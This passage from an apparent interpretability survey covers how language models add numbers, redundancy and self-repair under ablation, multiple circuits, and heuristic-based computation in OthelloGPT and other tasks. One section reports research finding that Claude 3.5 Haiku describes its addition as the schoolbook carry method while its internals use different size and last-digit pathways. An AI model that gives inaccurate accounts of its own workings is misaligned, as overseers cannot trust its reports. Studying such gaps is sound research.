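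Getting the last digit right seems to depend on pre-training, the initial training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums starting from random weights, it reached only 94.4% accuracy. Its stored number vectors had no prominent fast waves, and its answers were often off by one, as we would expect if the model estimated the sum well but didn't compute the last digit separately.

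GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights, reached 54.0% accuracy when trained from random weights. When the researchers instead gave it number vectors from a pre-trained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs, so the vectors contain something that makes addition easier to learn. Fast waves are the most likely explanation, but the experiment did not isolate them because it transferred whole vectors.

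### Separate digits, longer numbers and other tokenizers

The digit groups that Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B divide addition further, into hundreds, tens and units. OLMo 2 7B has such groups too. Swapping one group's activations in that model produced the intended answer in 44% to 54% of additions.

The experiment on carries by Baeumel and colleagues also bears on the window argument. After they swapped the units neurons in 347 + 231 = 578, the model favoured 572 over 582, but an estimate centred on 578 would favour 582, which is 4 away rather than 6. Across random problems, the candidate without the carry is nearer about half the time, yet they found that the model clearly preferred it on average. So Llama 3 8B appears to determine the tens digit separately instead of choosing the nearest number with the right last digit, unless the swapped neurons also contained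 some information about size.

Tokenization changes the task by determining whether the last digit can correct a rough estimate. If a model estimates 147 + 255 as 399 and writes the answer as one token, it can use the last digit to correct the estimate to 402, the nearest number that ends in 2. A model that writes one digit at a time must choose the hundreds digit first. The same estimate then leads it to write 3, which the last digit can't correct because it is written later.

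*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that such models look only one column ahead. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, that column is the tens, where 4 + 5 = 9 produces a carry only if the units do. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, a probe recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time while the model was generating the hundreds digit. As predicted, both models did poorly on the first digit when the tens added up to 9, whether or not there was a carry.

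The researchers overestimate how accurate a model would be if it guessed in these cases. They calculate 97.4% for the first digit by treating all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. But 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so a coin toss in those cases would give 95%. Without a solved example, Gemma-7B reached 97.1% and Mistral-7B 94.6%. With one, they reached 98.0% and 97.5%. The rule correctly identifies the hard problems, but the models usually do better on them than a coin toss.

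Llama 3 8B has the same difficulty when a number is too long for one token. It writes the answer to 111,382 + 111,634 as two tokens, 223 and then 016. To write 223, it must determine that 382 + 634 exceeds 999. The hundreds digits here add up to 9, so the carry has to come from the tens column. The model's accuracy dropped sharply on problems where a carry had to pass through such a column, but not on problems where the carry came directly from the hundreds column.

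Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found related errors in commercial models on sums of up to 100 digits. In many of these errors, the model carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. A noisy estimate of the carry, like the one Wen and colleagues describe in Qwen3-4B, would fail in the same places. In other errors, the model shifted one number by a few places before adding. Together, the two types accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

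GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits in each number was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so numbers of other lengths end with a shorter group. These results cover only the final answers, and some of the models may have worked through intermediate steps first.

A network can learn to represent a carry explicitly if its training encourages this. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* describes a small multiplication model that learned to do this when a space preceded each digit of the answer. The 2026 paper suggests that the training data of large models never forced them to develop a systematic carry.

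The size of a sum can affect how early the answer appears in a model's layers, even when each number is a single token. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the right answer to sums below 100 became the leading prediction around layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it emerged around layers 35 to 40 and became highly probable only in the last layer, 44. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that easy and hard sums may use different mechanisms, though the same mechanism might need more layers for larger numbers.

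### The model's own account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the schoolbook method, but the researchers found the same size and last-digit pathways when they traced the answer in this longer conversation.

They say the mismatch arose because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of the schoolbook method, and the model learned to produce similar ones. The pathways developed because they helped the model predict numbers, which didn't require it to be able to describe them.

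The answers 98 and 91 do not rule out a carry. Someone who used the schoolbook method but mistook the 6 for a 9 would also get 98, because 9 + 9 also produces a carry of 1. Suppressing the last-digit pathway gave better evidence against a carry, because the features for sums near 92 stayed active. If the tens digit depended on a carry from the units, it should have changed more. The graph is incomplete, so a carry could still exist in the untraced part. Even so, the model's account omits the estimate of size.

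*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that a model's description of an internal state be accurate and causally depend on that state. The schoolbook explanation is inaccurate, and if Lindsey and colleagues are right about its origin, it doesn't meet the causal requirement either.

Researchers have since trained models to describe their own internals, and some of these models describe them better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to a model already working with its own internal representations, which another model would have to translate. The paper does not regard this advantage as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

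## Why redundancy makes single parts look unimportant

Most of the evidence about arithmetic comes from removing parts of a network and measuring how much worse it performs. A large drop in performance is good evidence that a part matters, but a small drop is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other parts may be able to do the same work. Researchers call this redundancy. It differs from the division of labour between the size and last-digit pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where each supplies information the other lacks.

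### Duplicates, backups and surplus votes

Redundancy takes several forms:

- Duplicates act together on every input, and each is enough alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points to Llama-2 7B, in which several interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time when the model reasons in steps.
- A backup contributes little until another part fails, and then contributes more.
- Surplus votes are weak contributions that add up to more than the answer needs, although none is enough alone. The parallel circles in some modular-addition networks work partly like this.

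Suppose pathways A and B can both signal that the answer to 226 − 68 ends in 8, and a later component needs the signal from only one of them. Removing either pathway alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both makes it wrong. A researcher who tested one pathway at a time would conclude that neither matters. The results would be the same whether B was a duplicate or a backup. To tell which it is, the researcher has to check whether B becomes more active when A is removed.

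Now suppose that five rules each give one point to 158, while the rival answer 148 has 2.5 points:

| Rules removed | Points for 158 | Lead over 148 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 158 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 158 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 158 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 148 |

Accuracy doesn't change until the third removal, but the lead shrinks with each one, so measuring logits instead of accuracy reveals surplus votes. Measuring logits doesn't help with A and B, because the later component passes on the same signal whether it receives one input or two. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by 29 points, but they could not tell from accuracy alone whether the other rules had surplus votes or had become more active.

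The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is a standard way to divide credit among redundant parts. It is the average damage that removing a part does, taken over every possible order of removing the parts. With A and B, the answer is lost only when the second part is removed, and each part comes second in half of the orders, so each gets one half. With the five rules, the third removal always changes the answer, and each rule comes third in one fifth of the orders, so each gets one fifth.

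These shares are fair, but they don't show what kind of redundancy is present. Two parts that are both necessary also get one half each, and so does a backup that does nothing in normal use. Calculating the shares exactly also takes a lot of computation, since 20 parts have more than a million combinations.

A simpler measure compares joint damage with separate damage:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

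If losing the answer counts as damage of 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for duplicates or a backup, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for two indispensable parts. If damage is instead measured by the drop in the lead, the interaction between two of the five rules is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

Redundancy also affects circuit searches, which usually look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's performance. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when any one of several connections is enough, the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one of them. In the five-rule example, a search would keep three rules, and there are ten ways to choose them. The two it dropped are unnecessary only while the other three are working. Anyone who claims that a part is unnecessary should therefore specify which other parts were intact.

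### Backup heads in older models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a classic study, examined how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Mean-ablating all three reduced the lead of the right name over the wrong one by only 5%.

After the ablation, eight other heads supplied the name. Four of them had already behaved much like name movers before it, while the other four had either attended to both names equally or attended more to the wrong one.

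Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads again. Removing the name movers raised the eight backups' direct contribution to the lead from 0.57 to 1.68, and the lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. The backups already contributed to the lead before the name movers were removed, so they are partly duplicates as well.

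Backup heads also make it harder to judge whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues proposed that a complete circuit should respond to the removal of any of its parts in the same way as the full model. Their circuit of 26 heads passed this test when they removed heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the removals that would make the circuit and the model differ most, the two leads differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's original lead.

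They suspected that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout isn't necessary by finding similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight Google DeepMind model trained without it. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

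When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than it had before. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones.

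Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the output that isn't lost when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the prediction even improved after a head was ablated. Rushing and Nanda note that incomplete repair is fairly encouraging for circuit searches, because the most important heads still stand out. Heads of borderline importance are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

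### Repair that comes from the ablation itself

Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a scale S that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head with nothing else after it:

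change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda give about 30% as a rough indication of normalization's effect, but their paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of the head's direct effect or of the repair. The type of ablation also matters. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation always shortened the vector, while inserting the head's output from unrelated text shortened it about 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

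Gong and colleagues held the normalization scale fixed in GPT-2 small, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Normalization therefore can't explain most of the backup behaviour in that circuit.

Cancellation can also look like repair. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like a repair of 0.7, though no other part has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind, and which of them mattered most varied between prompts.

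Cancellation is also common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. This happened most often on certain tokens, including numbers. Ablating part of an arithmetic model may therefore remove something that the next layer would have cancelled.

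In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. They weakened and then reversed these neurons' signal in steps, while measuring 81 later components.

As the signal weakened, 68 of the 81 components changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these supported the right verdict more strongly. A backup that switches on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked.

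This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this task. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their links to words such as "true" and "lie", so the proportions may not hold for components in general. A backup that responds gradually could also produce a straight line, and Gong and colleagues found such a response as they removed more of the name movers.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes in one model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and the opposition from other heads faded almost to zero. Apparent repair is therefore probably a mixture of the two, and a single ablation can't separate them.

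### Many circuits for one behaviour

If several sets of parts can produce the same answer, a search may find any of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted such sets in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be calculated from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that the two are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

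The researchers tried every subset of the network's connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activity. On average, they found 536 such labellings per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent their steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this strict causal test did not single out one algorithm.

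Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

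These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The XOR network has only 18 connections, so many of its 85 circuits must be close variants of one another. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, and these rule out few explanations. Addition offers thousands of test problems, which can rule out more. But a language model also has vastly more parts, and Méloux and colleagues don't know which effect is larger at that scale.

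In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2 on the same name task. They searched for circuits by training an on/off switch for every connection, and penalized reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and always ranked the right name higher, yet they shared only 96 connections. Even without the penalty, 20 searches found circuits that used 6,560 different connections in total, and only 20 of those were in every circuit.

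Their results cast doubt on their conclusion that the model contains many separate mechanisms that are all active in normal use. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 connections in place. If the circuits were duplicates like A and B, accuracy should have fallen much less.

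The five-rule example behaves more like these circuits, since any three rules are enough but the remaining two are not. The search procedure may also be partly responsible, because the researchers trained it to find circuits whose removal does damage.

Another concern is that a circuit that works under zero ablation may show what part of a network can do alone rather than what it normally does. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a circuit of just three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time when every other connection was set to zero. But the circuit runs through what appears to be one of the heads that Wang and colleagues found to work against the right name in the intact model.

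Removing one part at a time can be misleading. In the full model, cutting any one of the same three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%.

Some of the variety may come from treating different problems as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another, such as the name task with a different number of people. Additions with and without carries could differ in the same way.

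### The cost of testing parts together

Testing every combination of parts is impossible in a language model, so recent methods test only some of them. Gong and colleagues start with a set of parts already known to matter. They ablate each other part twice, once with the known set present and once with it removed, and look for parts whose ablation has a larger effect when the known set is removed. In GPT-2 small, with 3 name mover heads as the known set and 141 other heads to test, this takes 284 evaluations. Testing every pair of the model's 144 heads would take 10,296.

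Given one of the eight known backups and one other head, both picked at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method that uses only the intact model does so about 67% of the time. But a researcher must already know which set of heads to remove, and the results were weaker in 12 tests on other prompts and groups of heads. The rankings agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of those tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

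Chen, Yang and colleagues instead combine the two directions of patching. Disrupting connections in a normal run misses some redundant ones, because the others keep the answer intact. Restoring connections in a disrupted run finds them, because each is enough to bring the answer back, but it can miss connections that work only together. Using both directions takes about twice the work of using one. The two searches must also be equally strict, or the method will mistake connections whose effects add up for redundant or indispensable ones.

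The overlap penalty that Chen, Jin and colleagues use requires a complete new search for each additional circuit, and it never establishes that no more exist. Counting every circuit would establish this, but it is feasible only in tiny networks. Even with five neurons per hidden layer, Méloux and colleagues had to leave the larger circuits out of their count.

For arithmetic, the method of Gong and colleagues is the most practical of these. Nikankin and colleagues list 3,200 important neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B, which form about 5.1 million pairs, but removing all the neurons for one rule and then testing each remaining neuron would take at most about 6,400 evaluations. If the other rules merely provided more support than the right answer needed, each neuron's effect on that answer's lead should stay about the same. If some were backups, their effects should grow.

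## Collections of heuristics in tasks other than arithmetic

Researchers have also reported collections of simple rules in networks that play a board game, compare lengths, recall facts and predict orbits. These reports suggest that such collections are not specific to arithmetic, although arithmetic could favour them because a model that answers in a single forward pass cannot write down carries. Some of these studies tested single neurons, while others looked only at behaviour.

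### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as E3.

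On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opens with C4, which removed a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to read the board from the network's activations, and got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a probe might work out the board itself instead of reading it from the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered this objection with linear probes in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Instead of classifying each square as empty, black or white, their probes classified it as empty, "mine" (the player to move) or "yours" (the opponent), and were right up to 99.6% of the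 time.

They also changed the colour of a disc in the network's internal board by adding a vector to the residual stream. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions then had 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit, so the network uses this board to choose moves. However, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a one-layer network also encodes the board, but that shallow networks don't use it for their predictions.

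*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) examines how the network works out the board and the legal moves. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This rule ignores the colours of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct its errors.

Other neurons respond to lines of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns. The researchers scored how well each neuron detected its patterns with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For 75.2% of the patterns, a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that served only one move scored above 0.99. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that served more than one move, the share rose to 90.6%.

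These local rules are compatible with the board representation. They describe how the network computes the board as an intermediate result and how it then uses the board. Like the remainder tests for modular addition, such rules could form an exact algorithm. One short instruction generates all 1,036 patterns: from each square, in each of the eight directions, take every line of opposing discs that ends in a disc of one's own.

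However, OthelloGPT's strict detectors miss about a quarter of the patterns, and the rule for A4, unlike a general rule for flipping discs, does not carry over to other parts of the board. Lin and colleagues' best guess is therefore that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they cannot rule out that it also uses a succinct algorithm.

Causal tests partly support this guess. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) described neurons with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

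For each playable square, the researchers then removed the neurons that responded to one of the patterns that make a move there legal. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when this pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. In their abstract, they report an effect 5 to 10 times as strong, but that figure describes how often the probability almost vanished on squares away from the centre. Even on those squares, it fell below a tenth of its original value in only 34% of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

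Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested a set of rules for flipping discs. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and mean-ablated the rest. In most layers, this reproduced the network's flips no better than ablating every neuron. Maar calls the result mild evidence against the account by Lin and colleagues, but notes that the test covered only one set of rules and that the result could be due to a programming error.

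Training data also affects whether a network treats identical boards alike. A version of OthelloGPT trained on about 140,000 championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites evidence that this version can treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid.

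### Comparing quantities with units

To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a person would usually convert both to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, argue that language models instead weigh two cues: which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit. They studied seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families.

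The right answer depends on a margin, calculated here with logarithms to base 10:

margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units, in metres. A negative margin means the second quantity is larger. Here the cues have opposite signs and almost cancel. All the models became much less accurate when the margin was close to zero.

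The researchers then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer with simple linear formulas that took different inputs. The table shows how much of the variance each formula explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close comparisons are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Inputs to the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 69% | 2% |
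| Both quantities in a common unit | 69% | 4% |
| Sizes of the number and unit differences | 71% | 6% |
| Only which side has the larger number and which the larger unit | 82% | 76% |

The result for close comparisons is the best evidence for heuristics, because a model that compared the quantities exactly should not be so predictable from two crude cues. But when the units differ in a close comparison, the side with the larger unit nearly always has the smaller number. The two cues then give the same information, and the 76% could reflect a consistent bias towards one side. A model that converted the units approximately and had this bias would produce a similar result.

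The gain across all comparisons is weaker evidence. If a model's preference levels off once the answer is obvious, a straight-line formula will fit it poorly even if the model calculates the margin exactly.

Sasaki and colleagues also looked for parts of the model's internal vectors that represented the number difference and the unit difference. They replaced these parts with values from two other prompts and checked whether the answer matched the sign of the new total. This worked better than the same test with the two quantities in a common unit. But the number difference plus the unit difference is exactly the margin, so a model that passes this test could be following the correct rule with its terms grouped differently. The experiment is good evidence that the model represents the two differences, but it doesn't show that the model combines them crudely.

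### Recalling a fact from several sources

Given "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a model should answer "Italy". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found four kinds of component that raise the score of the right answer in Pythia-2.8B:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries.
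- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLPs promote many countries, with no special preference for the right one.

The researchers classed an attention head as a subject head if its contribution from the subject was, on average, more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and used the reverse test for relation heads. Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when those facts are irrelevant. For example, one promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Most of the components could not answer alone. But when the prompt is about the Colosseum's country, all of them support "Italy", because it is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country.

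Chughtai and colleagues use a test for divisibility by 6 to illustrate how a model can add up heuristics. One circuit gives a point to even numbers, another gives a point to multiples of 3, and the model subtracts 1.5 points from every number's score. Only multiples of 6 score above zero. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to use such sums because several shallow circuits can replace a longer chain of steps.

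The researchers used few examples and counted a prompt as correct if the right answer was among the model's top ten. A more basic difficulty is that some addition at the end is guaranteed, because every component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. Beyond this, the researchers found that the contributions come from different sources and that each is too weak to produce the right answer alone.

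The sum also describes only the last stage of recall. Earlier work that Chughtai and colleagues build on found that early MLPs gather facts about the Colosseum at the position of its name in the prompt, which comes before the words that specify which fact to recall. Attention heads in later layers then extract the relevant fact.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for heuristics in a model's behaviour instead of its neurons. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples to predict other forces.

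The model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and that its cause remained unclear.

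They used a more general version of the test on Othello. In this version, a researcher gives each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trains a model further on a few examples. If the model's predictions depend on the board, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The predictions of the models they tested depended mainly on which moves were legal next, so the models tended to make similar predictions for different boards with the same legal moves.

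This result is compatible with the evidence from probes and edits, because OthelloGPT can compute a board and use it to find legal moves even if further training relies on whatever information is easiest to reuse. Likewise, the orbit model's failure on forces doesn't prove that it predicts positions with a bag of heuristics. Kepler described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them with a force, so a model that had learned Kepler's compact description could also fail a test on forces. To find out how the original model predicts positions, researchers would have to examine its computation before further training changes it.

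### The claim that heuristics are all there is

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* generalizes from findings like those in OthelloGPT to propose that networks handle new situations by combining learned heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. It offers a guess that one forward pass might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics. It also suggests, more tentatively, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them could be enough for artificial general intelligence.

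The post also acknowledges that its evidence is biased, because simple heuristics are easier to find than complex data structures. Researchers would therefore report more heuristics even if both were equally common.

Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raised objections that also apply to the wider claim that neural networks compute with many heuristics. One pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves, run in parallel, would look like a mass of unrelated local checks. To distinguish such a program from a bag of heuristics, the commenter proposed looking for a short description that generates the checks, as computer scientists do for families of circuits. Another noted that the obvious way to track an Othello board takes up to 60 sequential steps, while OthelloGPT has only eight layers. Its heuristics may therefore result from its limited depth, and a network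 that received the board directly might learn an exact procedure.

### Intermediate results used in order

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a clear counterexample to the idea of an unordered bag of heuristics. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to promote Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A rule linking Dallas directly to Austin would still have favoured Austin. The model also had such a shortcut, but it was too weak to keep the original answer.

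To show in the same way that another task involves more than independent heuristics, researchers would need to find an intermediate result, replace it, and check that the final answer changes to match. The test is most convincing with combinations that the model could not have memorised. OthelloGPT passes it, since its predictions follow the edited board even when no legal game could produce that board.

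Researchers should also check whether the network can answer without the intermediate result. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of an Othello game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions, so it probably uses both the board and simpler shortcuts.

These tests can refute the claim that a task uses only an unordered bag of heuristics, but not the post's broader claim, under which a chain of lookups from Dallas to Texas to Austin also counts as heuristics. The broader claim is false only if some of a network's computation cannot be described with simple functions that people can understand. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 of OthelloGPT did not fit Singh and colleagues' decision trees well, but the trees were limited to four conditions in a row, so longer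 rules might still describe some of those neurons.

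## Which form of explanation suits distributed computation

A network that adds modulo 59 could be explained by a table of its answers to all 3,481 pairs of numbers, or by the sentence "it adds the two numbers and wraps around at 59". The table is complete but needs a separate entry for every pair. The sentence is short, but it is equally true of a clock network, a pizza network and a pocket calculator programmed to do the same task. Neither explanation would help predict what the network will answer after losing a quarter of its neurons.

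A better explanation would accurately describe the process that this particular network uses, cover a large and known share of the inputs, be short enough for a person to work with, and correctly predict both the network's errors and the effects of interventions. Such predictions matter especially for redundant networks, because many different descriptions can fit an intact network.

The criteria for choosing an explanation compete with one another. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes a list of explanatory virtues for the field, discusses the tension between accuracy and simplicity. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem with measures of faithfulness and complexity.

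### Rule lists, geometry and shared algorithms

A weighted list of rules gives each rule a condition and the amount it adds to each answer's score. The rules need not have anything in common, so this form can describe an irregular network, but the list is long. The one that Nikankin and colleagues made for Llama 3 8B has 3,200 neurons for each operation, and about 9% of them have no label. Their labels also leave out the weights, which are needed to predict a particular mistake.

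A low-dimensional geometry gives a much shorter explanation. The helix describes a number with nine quantities, and it helps to explain why so many of GPT-J's answers are off by exactly 10. But it describes how the model represents the two numbers being added more accurately than how the MLPs combine them, and most of the evidence is about adding small numbers.

An abstract algorithm with many implementations, such as the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, describes networks of several designs. It is useful for predicting general trends but not the effects of damage to a particular network, because it leaves out the details that differ between networks.

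### Neurons as samples of an integral

Modular-addition networks have hundreds of neurons that follow the same formula and differ mainly in phase. A law for the whole population describes how the phases are distributed and what the neurons' effects add up to, without describing each neuron separately. The majority vote that He and colleagues described is one such law. Yip and colleagues found another in networks with constant attention, where the MLP has to double the angle of the midpoint between the two numbers. They explain this step as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with each neuron supplying one rectangle.

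The idea works even with a few neurons. For 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock, the midpoint lies at 15° and the answer, 1, at 30°. Suppose eight neurons face the directions 0°, 45°, 90° and so on around the circle. A neuron facing θ has activation ReLU(cos(15° − θ)), so it is active only if the midpoint is within 90° of θ. It adds its activation times cos(C − 2θ) to the score of a candidate at angle C, so an active neuron raises the scores of candidates at 2θ the most. The table leaves out the midpoint's distance from the centre, which scales all the scores equally.

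| Neuron's direction | Activation | Direction it favours | Push on 0 | Push on 1 | Push on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315° | 0.50 | 270° | 0 | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| 0° | 0.97 | 0° | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 45° | 0.87 | 90° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0.26 | 180° | −0.26 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Other four | 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The most active neuron favours 0, but the sum favours 1. Together the eight neurons point to 27°, close to the correct 30°. Sixteen evenly spaced neurons would point to 30.3°.

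If we multiply the sum by the spacing between neighbouring neurons and keep adding neurons, it approaches an integral over all directions θ:

∫ ReLU(cos(s − θ)) × cos(wc − 2θ) dθ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here s is the direction of the midpoint, and 2s is the angle of the sum. For the right answer, the integral is ⅔, or about 0.67. Eight neurons approximate it as 0.62, and sixteen as 0.66.

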